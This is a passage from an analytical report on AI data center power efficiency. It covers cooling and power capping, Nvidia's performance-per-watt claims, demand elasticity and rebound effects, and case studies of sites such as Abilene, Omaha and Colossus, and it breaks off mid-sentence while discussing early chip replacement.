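Warmer cooling water is the main way to lower PUE. Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack to take water at 45°C. Outside air can cool water to that temperature in many climates, so the chillers run less often. In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, Nvidia gives a PUE of about 1.25 for Blackwell systems (the generation of the GB200 and GB300), which still use air for about a fifth of their cooling. It gives 1.1 for Vera Rubin, which is cooled entirely by liquid.

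These are probably averages, not peak values. Nvidia notes that a site in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona might need it for much of the year and chillers on the worst days. The Arizona site has to reserve power for those chillers, so its peak PUE falls less than its average PUE. In cooler weather, it could use the reserved power for computing if its wiring and controls allow this, but its computing speed would then vary with the season. Ibarra and colleagues don't count better cooling as an advantage for Rubin in their comparisons, because most data centers have to accommodate several kinds of hardware.

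Better power conversion offers a smaller gain. Halving the losses that Mughees and colleagues give for the rack's power supply and voltage regulators would send roughly 7% to 10% more power to the chips. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to reduce conversion losses, including higher-voltage direct current and new kinds of transformers. Savings inside the rack raise compute per watt but don't lower PUE.

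### Power that racks reserve but don't use

A rack that draws more power than its circuit can carry trips a breaker or overheats the wiring. Designers therefore reserve each rack's maximum draw and stop adding racks when the reservations add up to the site's limit. But the racks rarely all peak together. Reserved power goes unused when chips wait for memory, pause while progress is saved, or have no requests to process. This may be one reason data centers use only about half of their grid connection capacity on average.

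An operator can recover some of the idle power by capping each chip's power. A chip that reaches its cap slows down, but it loses proportionally less speed than power because it can run at a lower voltage. Two versions of Blackwell illustrate this. According to SemiAnalysis, the 700-watt B100 does 1,750 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the 1,200-watt, liquid-cooled GB200 does 2,500 trillion. The B100 uses 42% less power but is only 30% slower, so it does 20% more computation per watt. A developer would need 43% more B100s than GB200s to reach the same total speed, which makes sense only if power is scarcer than chips.

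A fixed cap still leaves power unused when a rack has little to do. Nvidia's Dynamic Power Software, a preview version in 2026, measures what each rack draws and lends unused power to other racks in the same group. Nvidia combines this with tuned chip settings and warm-water cooling under the name MaxLPS. In its developer blog, it reports that MaxLPS reduced the power budgeted for each GB200 rack from 125 to 90 kW without lowering the rack's output:

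125 ÷ 90 = 1.39

A site with 12.5 MW for racks can hold 138 instead of 100. For Vera Rubin, the budget per rack fell from 136 to 101 kW, which makes room for 35% more racks. Nvidia also reports a gain of about 1.5 times in performance per watt on the GB200, slightly more than the extra racks explain.

Nvidia ran these tests itself, on chips serving the models Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 to users. The baseline budget of 136 kW for Vera Rubin is far below the rack's 227 kW maximum, so it probably reflects that workload's peak power draw.

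Training leaves less unused power for extra racks. The chips in a large training run do the same steps at the same time, so their power peaks coincide, and slowing one chip can hold up the rest. Nvidia advises operators who start with a lot of training to fill fewer rack positions at first and add racks as the site shifts towards serving users. Extra racks also need space, cooling, network connections and local wiring that can carry each rack's maximum draw, and an older hall may lack some of these.

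Capping also makes a site's peak capacity, the combined top speed of its chips, less meaningful. Under Nvidia's specifications, a 100 MW site with MaxLPS holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs in about 556 racks. At 227 kW each, those racks would draw 126 MW before cooling, so the site can't run every chip at its highest setting at once.

### Software and the work a site gets done

Peak capacity is only the starting point for what a site produces:

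results per second = computing capacity × utilization ÷ operations per result

Programmers can get more results, such as training tokens processed or replies to users, from the same chips with the same peak capacity. They can raise utilization, so that the chips spend less time waiting, or find methods that need fewer operations per result.

In the tests that Patel and Nishball report, the GPT-3-sized model trained on the same number of H100s throughout 2024, and only Nvidia's software changed. Utilization rose from 34% to 54% at 16 bits, which means almost 60% more training per chip, and from 29.5% to 39.5% at 8 bits. Engineers had merged steps that used to run separately and reduced the part of each chip that handled communication.

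Gains of this size can't continue for long, because utilization cannot exceed 100%. Patel and Nishball found only a slight improvement for a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, between November 2024 and April 2025. Very large runs also tend to have lower utilization than smaller tests. Meta reached 41% when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, compared with about 54% in a test with 2,304 chips. New hardware also usually has immature software at first. As of August 2025, Patel and Nishball knew of no large training run completed on the GB200, partly because the racks were unreliable. A site that installs the newest chips may need months before its useful output catches up with its peak capacity.

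People often credit hardware with gains that come partly from software. MLPerf is a set of industry benchmarks in which companies run the same tasks under common rules. In MLPerf, the cloud company Lambda trained a model on GB300s 1.27 times as fast as the best earlier result on GB200s. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* separates this speedup into factors of 1.12 from the new chips and 1.13 from newer software.

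Developers can also reduce the number of operations that training requires. In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token, so a model 2.3 times as large needs about 2.3 times the computation. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its weights for each token. Patel and Nishball estimate that the main training run of the dense Llama 3 405B would cost $29.1 million on H100s, compared with about $5 million for the mixture-of-experts models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The models differ in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the method alone. But a developer who finds a way to reach the same quality with half the operations gains as much as by doubling the site, with the same chips, power and utilization.

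### Claims of tenfold and fiftyfold gains

Nvidia advertises much larger improvements than any in the table of chips, all measured in tokens served to users. Its post on performance per watt claims up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt for the GB300 compared with the H100's generation on DeepSeek-R1, and up to 10 times for Vera Rubin compared with Blackwell on Kimi K2. For a group of newer open models, *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* gives the GB300 a smaller lead over the H100's generation, "up to 25x". *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims up to 30 times for Vera Rubin over the GB300 on coding by AI agents.

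Peak speed explains only a little of this. Even at 4 bits, the GB300 does less than four times as much computation per watt as the H100 does at 8 bits. Most of the rest comes from how models are served to users. A model writes a reply one token at a time, and the chips have to read the model's weights from memory for each token. If a hundred users share a batch, one read can produce a hundred tokens, one for each user. Very fast replies require small batches, which leave the chips mostly waiting for memory.

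Newer racks are much better at this because memory bandwidth rose from 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100 to 8 on Blackwell and 19.2 on Rubin, and 72 closely linked GPUs can divide the reading among them. As the required speed rises, the older system eventually can't deliver it, so the ratio between new and old has no upper limit. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, the GB200 produces about 7 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 when each user gets 54 tokens per second, and 20 times as many at 100 tokens per second.

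The baseline matters just as much. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, measured a tenfold gain for Vera Rubin over the GB200 with DeepSeek R1. Ibarra and colleagues found that the comparison used GB200 results from 2025 and that the gain reached tenfold only at around 150 tokens per second per user. They then compared CoreWeave's Rubin results, which they had not verified, with their own July 2026 tests of the GB300. Rubin's lead per megawatt was about 2 times at up to 100 tokens per second, about 4 times at 200, and 5.4 times at 300, where the GB300 could barely run.

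As a second check, Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that Vera Rubin reached up to 3.7 times the GB300's throughput in September 2026. Rubin chips also draw more power, so the gain per watt is up to about 2.9 times, based on the figures in the table. A gain of two to four times seems reasonable to expect for most serving, and more for customers who pay for very fast replies.

Training can't improve by anything close to 10 or 50 times per generation. It processes long stretches of text at once, with no user waiting for the next token, so each reading of the weights serves many tokens and the chips spend more of their time on arithmetic. H100s already reach 40% to 50% of their peak speed in training, so eliminating all the time they spend waiting would make them at most 2.5 times as fast. Any further gain has to come from higher peak speed or fewer operations.

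Nvidia's claims about training are accordingly modest. It projects that Vera Rubin can train a very large mixture-of-experts model with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 needs. Each GPU draws about 1.5 times as much power, so Vera Rubin would do about 2.7 times as much training per watt. In June 2026, MLPerf's training results showed the GB300 up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 with the same number of chips, or about 1.4 times as fast per watt.

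Serving capacity is growing faster than peak speed, however. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as speed. A count in H100e, which is based only on 8-bit speed, increasingly understates how many users a site can serve.

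### The gains together at 100 MW

Suppose a site has 100 MW of facility power, a peak PUE of 1.4 and, as in the earlier example, 1,000 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Its developer then makes three hardware changes.

| Change | What it alters in the identity | Multiplier | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 71,000 H100e |
| Chips two years newer, at 40% a year | Compute per watt | 1.96 | 140,000 H100e |
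| Peak PUE of 1.2 | Peak PUE | 1.17 | 163,000 H100e |
| Racks budgeted at 90 kW instead of 125 | Compute per watt | 1.39 | 227,000 H100e |

Computing capacity is now 3.2 times what it was. If better software also raises utilization from 35% to 45%, the site completes 4.1 times as many operations per second. If new methods then halve the operations needed for each result, it produces 8.2 times as many results. The site's power limit is still 100 MW. The software numbers are only illustrative.

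Multiplying all the gains together is somewhat optimistic, because one gain can reduce another. Busier chips usually draw more power, so higher utilization leaves less unused power for adding racks. For a site that mostly trains models, it may be safer to assume room for 10% more racks rather than 39%. Its computing capacity would then be about 180,000 H100e, or 2.5 times the starting value.

Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW site can run about 76,000 H100s. Nvidia's design for Rubin, which comes four years after the H100, fits 40,000 GPUs into the same power. Their combined peak is 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 354,000 H100e, which is 4.6 times as much as the H100 site. That figure includes the extra chips that can't all run at their highest setting at once. At 16 bits, the factor is 2.1.

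## Why a more efficient site stays full

The Rubin design has 4.6 times the computing capacity of the H100 site only if its developer uses all 100 MW again. A developer who wanted no more computation than before could install fewer chips and draw about 22 MW. The argument that developers will fill the site anyway has three premises:

1. The power envelope stays the same while chips improve.
2. Another watt of chips is worth more to the developer than it costs.
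3. Another watt is still worth more than it costs once the chips are more efficient.

If all three hold, the developer keeps adding chips until the power runs out, and computing capacity rises in proportion to compute per watt.

A site's power envelope can grow a lot over several years, so the argument works best for periods of a year or two. If the envelope grows, the site may well stay full, but its power use will no longer be constant.

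### What a megawatt of chips earns

A rough calculation supports the second premise. At the rental price of $2.40 an hour and the 1.31 kilowatts per H100 that Newkirk and colleagues use, a megawatt of H100s rented all year earns about $16 million. Epoch AI puts the full yearly cost of a megawatt of IT power at $8.5 million, including servers, building, electricity and upkeep. So the last megawatt seems to earn about twice what it costs.

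That ratio is uncertain because few owners rent out every chip for every hour, and because the cost is for GB200 systems, which should earn more per megawatt than H100s. The cost also depends on how long the servers last. Epoch AI estimates it at about $13 million if they last three years and $7 million if they last seven, which gives ratios of 1.2 and 2.3.

Developers have also already paid for the building when they decide whether to fill it. Building and filling a site costs $8.5 million a year, while filling an existing empty building adds about $6.9 million. Once the chips are in place, switching them off mainly saves about $0.6 million of electricity, so the owner would keep them running even if computation lost nine-tenths of its value. A half-empty building is therefore more likely than one full of idle chips.

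The third premise is harder to defend. More efficient chips make computation more plentiful, and people normally put the first units of anything to their best uses. If the extra computation is worth much less than the computation before it, a developer might stop short of the site's power limit.

### How much power a developer wants

The following model is a simple illustration, not a published result. It gives the power a developer would choose if there were no limit. Let *e* be compute per watt and *c* the full yearly cost of a watt, so that a unit of computation costs *c ÷ e*. Let ε (epsilon) be the *price elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. At ε = 0.5, a 10% fall in price raises the quantity people want by about 5%. Then:

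computation wanted = A × (e ÷ c)^ε

power wanted = computation wanted ÷ e = A × e^(ε−1) ÷ c^ε

*A* stands for the size of the market. The site stays full as long as the power wanted exceeds the envelope.

When ε is above 1, better chips make the developer want more power, so efficiency alone can never leave a site partly empty. When ε is below 1, better chips reduce the power the developer wants, but often slowly. Suppose the site has 100 MW, the developer wants 300 MW, and ε is 0.5. If efficiency doubles, computation costs half as much and the developer wants 41% more of it, which takes 212 MW. At four times the original efficiency, the developer wants 150 MW. Efficiency must rise ninefold before demand falls to 100 MW and further gains start to leave power unused. That would take six and a half years at 40% a year, and by then the site would do nine times as much computation as at the start.

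This example is more extreme than it looks. At ε = 0.5, the price has to fall to a ninth of its current level before demand triples. So a developer who would triple the site's power at today's cost must value the last watt at nine times its cost, while the rental price suggests a ratio of about two. The table shows how much the result depends on this ratio.

| Elasticity ε | Efficiency gain needed if the last watt is worth 2 times its cost | Efficiency gain needed if it is worth 9 times its cost |
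|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times (under 1 year) | 2.1 times (2 years) |
| 0.5 | 2 times (2 years) | 9 times (6.5 years) |
| 0.8 | 16 times (8 years) | over 6,000 times (26 years) |
| 1 or more | never | never |

(Gain in compute per watt before any power is left unused, and the time this takes at 40% a year.)

Nobody seems to have measured ε for AI computation. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrencies that run on useful computation, gives two estimates for cloud computing, 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013 and about 0.5 from a more recent study. Since one is above 1 and the other below, they don't show whether better chips make developers want more power or less.

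At ε = 0.5 and efficiency gains of 40% a year, the power wanted stays constant if demand at unchanged prices grows by 18% a year. Actual growth seems to be much faster. The world's 8-bit AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. That fall in price would raise the computation people want by only 22% at ε = 0.5, and by only 61% even at ε = 1.2. The rest of the growth implies that demand at unchanged prices rose by at least 60%. Some of the capacity was built ahead of demand, so the true number may be lower, but 60% is far above the 18% needed.

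So the third premise probably holds for now, mainly because demand is growing and less because it responds strongly to price. If growth stopped, a site in the middle row of the table could have spare power within a few years.

The model treats all of a developer's computation as if it took place at one site. If a company had twenty sites and needed slightly less power than it had available, it would probably empty the ones with the worst cooling or the most expensive electricity and keep the others full.

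### The cost of a watt of chips

Most of *c* is the price of the servers. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time, so it applies the same $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power to every site, regardless of the chips or the date. Newer chips cost more each, but they also draw more power and do more computation per watt.

A rough check supports this. If performance per dollar grows by 49% a year and performance per watt by 40%, the cost per watt falls by about 6% a year after inflation. Epoch AI's range for growth in performance per dollar is 36% to 66%, so the annual change in cost per watt could be anywhere from a 3% rise to a 16% fall.

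The newest chips may break the pattern. The broker Bernstein estimated $35 billion per gigawatt for the GB200 generation, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Foxconn, which assembles the servers, expects up to $47 billion for Vera Rubin, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That is a third more, although the two estimates may not include the same costs. Rubin does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as the GB200, so each operation would still cost about 40% less.

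A much steeper rise in cost per watt would undermine the argument. If the cost per watt doubled whenever efficiency doubled, computation would never get cheaper. Developers would want the same amount of computation as before and would need half the power for it, however elastic their demand. Nvidia can push prices somewhat in that direction, because a developer with scarce power will pay a lot for better chips. But it would lose sales if developers could no longer profit from using their last watts to run more chips. Higher chip prices would probably move profit from developers to Nvidia well before they left much power unused.

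### Huang's revenue argument

In March 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, presented the case for full sites as advice to other chief executives. Morgan Stanley's *Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes him as telling investors that AI factories are always power-limited and that tokens per watt is therefore "the single most important thing" for a company's revenue. Huang has since left Nvidia. Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) dates the announcement of his resignation to November 12.

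The argument has a simple form:

revenue = power × tokens per unit of energy × price per token

With power fixed, a company can earn more only by producing more tokens from each unit of energy or by charging more for them. Huang's keynote example does both. It splits a gigawatt equally among four levels of service, from a free one to a fast one that might cost $45 per million tokens. RCR Wireless' *Agents, inference and token economics* reports that, in this example, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems earns five times as much as a gigawatt of Blackwell systems. Much of the advantage comes from the fast, expensive services, where Nvidia claims its largest gains.

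RCR Wireless calls Nvidia's keynote a sales pitch, and at least one number in it is suspect. Nvidia puts the cost of an empty gigawatt site at $40 billion, spread over 15 years. Epoch AI estimates $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works, and about $40 billion for the whole site including servers. A higher fixed cost makes the price of Nvidia's chips look less important.

The equation is correct, but Huang's example holds prices constant as output rises. That is reasonable for one company that upgrades before its rivals. If every company doubles its output, prices have to fall until customers want twice as many tokens. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, prices would fall to a quarter of their original level and total revenue would halve. With an elasticity of 1.2, prices would fall to 56% and revenue would rise by 12%. SiliconANGLE's *Reframing Jensen's Law* (2025) mostly supports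 Huang's argument but also says that price cuts raise revenue only where elasticity is above 1, and that the link between efficiency and revenue weakens if capital or demand is the limit. It advises operators to upgrade only if power will remain scarce for another 12 to 24 months.

Sites can stay full even where Huang's claim about revenue fails. A developer whose revenue per megawatt drops from $16 million to $12 million would still fill a site that costs $8.5 million per megawatt to run. A company with no serious rivals could be an exception. If its customers didn't respond much to price, it could earn more by holding back computation to keep prices high. This doesn't look like a real risk at present because several developers are competing for the same customers.

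### Rebound and backfire

Economists have studied a similar problem since 1865, when William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines increased demand for coal (*Expert Assessment*, 2025). In 1980, Daniel Khazzoom applied the idea to household appliances. An efficient appliance is cheaper to run, so people use it more, and efficiency standards save less energy than engineers expect. Leonard Brookes argued around the same time that efficiency could raise a whole economy's energy use. Harry Saunders named this the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate in 1992 and showed that it can follow from standard models of economic growth.

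*Rebound* is the share of an expected energy saving that people lose by using more:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

When rebound exceeds 100%, total energy use rises, which is called *backfire*. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) separates direct rebound, where people use more of the service that became efficient, from indirect rebound, where they use more of other things. It summarizes a simulation in which every sector of an economy became 5% more efficient. Energy use was 3.5% lower at first (30% rebound) and 2.5% lower in the long run (50% rebound). A similar simulation for Spain found a long-run rebound of 87%.

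A full data center has a rebound of exactly 100%. When compute per watt doubles, a 100 MW site could do the same work on 50 MW. But the developer fills the site again, so none of the potential 50 MW saving occurs, and the rebound is 1 − 0 ÷ 50 = 100%. The next table compares this with the model's results for a developer with unlimited access to power.

| Situation | Power before | Power after efficiency doubles | Rebound |
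|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on power, ε = 0.5 | 100 MW | 71 MW | 41% |
| No limit on power, ε = 1.2 | 100 MW | 115 MW | 130% |
| Full site with a 100 MW envelope | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100% |

Without a power limit, the rebound depends on how customers respond to lower prices. At a full site, prices don't have to fall, because the developer already wanted more computation than the site could do. Better chips supply some of that extra computation. The rebound is therefore the same for ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.2, as long as the limit still binds after the upgrade.

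The two mechanisms also respond differently to policy. An electricity tax weakens ordinary rebound because it cancels part of the price fall. At a full site, a modest tax only reduces the developer's profit.

Backfire can't happen at a site that always draws its full power envelope, because the site has no more power to draw. Real sites draw less than their envelope on average, so software that uses the spare power can raise a site's yearly energy use without raising its limit. Otherwise, backfire requires larger envelopes or new sites.

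Both are common, but neither proves backfire. Efficiency may explain only a small part of the rapid growth in site power that Epoch AI reports. To establish backfire, one would have to know how much power AI would use if chips had stopped improving. It might use less, because AI would be too expensive for most of its present uses, or more, because each reply would take more electricity.

*Expert Assessment* treats Meta as a clear example of rebound. Meta's electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, and the company's researchers linked the increase to new uses that the gains had made possible. This fits backfire well, but outsiders would see much the same pattern if Meta had been adding AI to its products anyway.

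### The flat decade

Newkirk and colleagues write that electricity use by American data centers stayed flat through the 2010s because efficiency gains offset the growth in computing. Worldwide, efficiency gains offset much but not all of the growth. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data center workloads rose by 340%, from 180 million to 800 million, while energy use rose by only 20% to 70%. Energy per workload therefore fell by 62% to 73%.

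Electricity use stayed flat during the plateau because better equipment happened to offset the growth in computing. Computation rose while power stayed the same, as at a full site, but power was not the limit. In the model, this is a developer who wants less power than the envelope allows and whose demand grows just fast enough to make up for better chips. If demand had grown more slowly, electricity use would have fallen, whereas at a full site it would have stayed the same.

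Efficiency gains held total electricity use down for about ten years during the plateau. A flat total therefore doesn't prove that power is scarce, and efficiency doesn't always lead to more electricity use, contrary to what people who cite Jevons sometimes suggest.

Some of those gains also came from moving work out of companies' own server rooms and into large cloud data centers, which use a much smaller share of their electricity for cooling. Companies can make that saving only once for each workload they move.

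Demand has changed even more. Newkirk and colleagues argue that AI models improve when developers give them more computation, so efficiency gains now go toward more capable models instead of reducing energy use. A company in the 2010s had little reason to process its payroll ten times as often when computing became cheaper, but an AI developer can nearly always think of a larger model to train or another experiment to run, and so can its competitors. The results may not always justify the cost.

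### The Abilene expansion

OpenAI's recent decision not to expand Stargate Abilene in Texas appears at first to be evidence against the second premise, that another watt is very valuable. According to Converge Digest, the developer Crusoe first delivered two buildings of 100 MW each and then began a second phase that brings the campus to 1.2 GW. OpenAI had planned to add another 900 MW, for a total of 2.1 GW, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that the company changed its mind.

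The accounts differ on the reason. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) blames OpenAI's changing needs and long financing negotiations with Oracle, its cloud partner. A CNBC report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Walking Away From Expanding Its Stargate Data Center With Oracle*, says OpenAI wanted clusters with newer Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* cites The Information as saying that power for the expansion was still about a year away, by which time Vera Rubin would be available. Oracle called the coverage false, but its statements didn't address whether it had dropped the expansion lease. OpenAI said it had put the additional capacity in other locations.

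The story about newer chips makes sense only if the lease would have committed OpenAI to Blackwell, because a site that gets its power in a year could otherwise use whatever chips are on sale then. Such a commitment would have given OpenAI a good reason to refuse, since it would have used scarce power on chips that do less than half as much 8-bit computation per watt as the next generation. A developer can want more power and still turn down a site with the wrong chips or financing.

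Other companies wanted the space. To keep a competitor's chips out, Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to secure it and approached Meta as a tenant, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that three weeks after the first news of OpenAI's decision, Crusoe announced it would build two buildings and a 900 MW power plant for Microsoft on the adjacent land. The campus should still reach 2.1 GW.

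This supports the argument only weakly. At Abilene, a large site with a plausible route to power found another tenant within weeks. But the expansion had no power yet, so OpenAI didn't leave any working megawatts empty. Microsoft didn't take over spare power either, because its project comes with a new power plant and the first building will get power in mid-2027.

Microsoft also declined an optional 700 MW at a campus that the cloud company Nscale plans in Texas but kept its existing agreement there, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). This was also future capacity. It would become real evidence against the argument if Nscale built the addition and couldn't find anyone to use it.

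### What would leave power unused

**Weak demand** is the most plausible reason a site would stop using all its power. If the last watt is worth twice its cost and ε is 0.5, the developer of a 100 MW site wants 141 MW, and a 29% fall in demand would remove the shortage. Power use wouldn't fall at once, because chips that are already running cost little to keep on. The developer would first cancel expansions and stop replacing old chips. An outside observer might see no change in the site's power use for a year or more after the developer stopped wanting more power.

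A chip shortage would leave power unused even with strong demand, and this may already be happening in China. Better chips don't necessarily increase the amount of unused power. A Rubin chip draws about two and a half times as much power as an H100, so a developer that can get only 50,000 chips will use far more of its power with Rubin chips than with H100s.

**A much higher chip cost per watt** would double the full yearly cost of a megawatt, from $8.5 million to $17 million, only if servers cost about 2.4 times as much and everything else stayed the same. Foxconn's estimate for Vera Rubin is only 24% above the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses.

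**Power charges** can encourage or discourage power use. Newkirk and colleagues note that utilities charge a capacity fee as well as a price per kilowatt-hour. A fee for reserved capacity is the same whether or not the site uses the power, so the developer has a reason to use all of it. A price per kilowatt-hour discourages use, but electricity is such a small part of the total cost that it would have to cost about fourteen times as much to cancel a margin of roughly $7.5 million per megawatt.

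High prices in a few hours of the year are more likely to make an owner switch chips off. A megawatt of H100s earns about $1,800 an hour at the rental price, so its owner would gain by switching them off whenever electricity costs more than $1,800 per megawatt-hour, which is over twenty times the average industrial price. Wholesale prices can go that high when a grid is close to running out of power, but they rarely stay there for long, and the site would fill up again as soon as they fell.

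## New buildings and replaced chips at the same power

A developer can raise computation per megawatt by adding a building with the newest chips or by replacing the chips in an existing building. The second option, including any changes to cooling and wiring it needs, is called a *refit*. A refit keeps the whole site at its old power limit, as in the earlier 100 MW examples. A new building raises the site's total power, so a comparison at constant power has to be between individual buildings. Most of the recent evidence is about new buildings.

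### Five buildings in Omaha

The buildings at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, are similar enough to compare well. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each with an estimated 79 MW of IT power and a cost of $3.0 billion, or about $38 per watt. Building 1 opened in April 2024 with about 40,000 H100e. Building 2 opened seven months later and added 48,000, bringing the total to 88,000. Dividing each addition by 79 MW gives the computation per megawatt.

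| Building | Opening | H100e added | H100e per MW of IT power | Relative to building 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 506 | 1.0 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 608 | 1.2 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 1,405 | 2.8 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 | 3,848 | 7.6 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 5,076 | 10.0 |

The finished site would have five times the IT power of building 1 and almost 23 times its computing capacity. If all five buildings used building 1's chips, the site would have 200,000 H100e instead of 904,000.

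Computation per megawatt grows by 58% a year from building 1 to building 3 and by 86% a year from building 3 to building 5, both well above the long-run rate of 40%. Building 5 would need chips about twice as efficient as Nvidia's Rubin, which provides roughly 2,450 H100e per megawatt of IT power at maximum power. Two years of progress at 40% a year would close that gap, so the projection isn't absurd. But Google would have to match Rubin's unusually large jump in 8-bit speed and then nearly double it.

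The series can't prove that efficiency rises, because Epoch AI partly assumes it. Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling towers, using satellite images and an air permit, but it largely infers the chips from a building's owner and opening date. Its estimate therefore includes better chips for later buildings whether or not Google installed them. Buildings 4 and 5 are even more speculative. Their land was cleared but empty in May 2026, and Epoch AI expects them mainly because the site has room.

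Epoch AI's estimates have also changed a lot. In June 2026, it expected the site to be finished a year earlier than it does now, with 320,000 H100e. It also estimated that the first two buildings had 65,000 H100e in November 2024, but it now estimates 88,000 for that date. Because the date had already passed, this second change must come from new assumptions or information.

### Sites with better-known chips

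The evidence is firmer at Colossus 1, the Memphis site that xAI (now SpaceXAI) first powered with gas turbines, because Elon Musk published a breakdown of its chips. By February 2025, it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts this at 200,000 H100e on 278 MW of IT power, or 719 H100e per megawatt. In July 2025, xAI installed 30,000 Blackwell chips in GB200 systems, which added 76,000 H100e on 62 MW, or 1,226 H100e per megawatt.

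In the same building, GB200 systems do 1.7 times as much computation per megawatt as H100 systems. The GB200 came out two years after the H100, so the gain is about 30% a year, much less than in the Omaha series.

Nobody outside the company has metered the two groups of chips separately. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI explains that it multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip where it knows which chips are used. Figures from Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to use the whole site, partly check the total. Anthropic put the site at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, compared with about 1.5 from Epoch AI's figures.

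xAI's next site, Colossus 2, uses only Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives it 1.112 million H100e on 946 MW, which is 1,175 per megawatt and close to the figure for the Blackwell chips at Colossus 1.

New buildings don't always bring more efficient chips, however. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 300,000 H100e on 398 MW in June 2025. By October 2026 it had 818,000 on 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Power grew 2.6-fold and computing capacity 2.7-fold, so computation per megawatt hardly changed. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon has used its own Trainium2 chip throughout. A company that designs its own chips may prefer to keep ordering one that works, especially if it wants thousands of them to train a model together.

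### What a refit involves

Refitting an old site with new chips could add much more computing capacity than constructing one more building. If Google put building 5's chips into Omaha's first three buildings, their capacity would rise from 199,000 to about 1.2 million H100e with no increase in IT power. The grid connection, substation and outer walls could stay, but much of the equipment inside might need to be replaced.

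The main difficulty is that new racks use the same power in a much smaller space. Suppose an ordinary hall has 10 MW for 1,000 racks that draw 10 kW each. The same 10 MW could run only 44 Vera Rubin racks at their 227 kW maximum. Most of the floor would be empty, but each occupied position would need new cables and distribution units to supply about 23 times as much power. The change is smaller in halls that already hold H100s, because their existing racks draw more power each.

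Such racks also need liquid cooling, so an air-cooled hall needs pumps, heat exchangers, leak detectors and pipes to every rack. Some companies would rather change the design before they finish the building. Meta wrote off $1.34 billion in late 2022 when it changed its plans to suit hotter AI chips, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Why AI Chips Need Plumbing* (2026).

Weight can also be a problem, because a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs weighs well over a tonne and many older halls have raised floors meant for lighter cabinets. The refitted hall may hold less weight in total because it has fewer racks, but each rack puts a greater load on the floor beneath it. Engineers may have to reinforce the floor or put the new racks directly on the concrete slab.

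Improving the cooling at an old site leaves more power for computers, which can cover part of the cost of refitting it. In Latitude Media, the consultant Peter Hans Hirschboeck gives the example of a site with a 100 MW connection and a peak PUE of 1.7, which leaves 59 MW for computers. Lowering the peak PUE to 1.5 raises that to 67 MW. He expects such projects to take months, compared with years for a new site, though his firm advises on energy infrastructure, so he has some interest in these projects going ahead. He thinks the best candidates are air-cooled buildings from before 2020, but their racks and floors also need the most change for AI.

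A hall earns less or nothing during a refit. Crews can refit one section at a time, but then they have to keep power and cooling running for the rest. Compute Forecast's *AI Cooling Retrofits Need a Plan* is about this problem. A training cluster is harder to divide than a hall that serves users because its chips work on one job and share a network.

By September 2025, xAI had removed some of the air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 and was adding large cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that the site's capacity fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e and recovered by November 7, when a third substation was due to power the building. At $2.40 an hour for each H100e, losing 67,000 of them for the 51 days before capacity recovered would cost about $200 million, or 1.5% of the site's cost, which Epoch AI estimates at $12.9 billion. The real loss may have been smaller, because satellite images show the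 missing chillers but not whether xAI switched any chips off.

### When scarce power justifies early replacement

A developer whose site is full has to remove old chips to make room for new ones. It therefore gains only the difference between them. Servers and networking cost about $26 per watt of IT power, by the same Epoch AI estimate that gives $38 per watt for a whole site. Spread evenly over five years, that is $5.20 a year. Call the computation from a watt of old chips one unit, and suppose a watt of new chips provides three. Replacement then adds two units, so it pays if:

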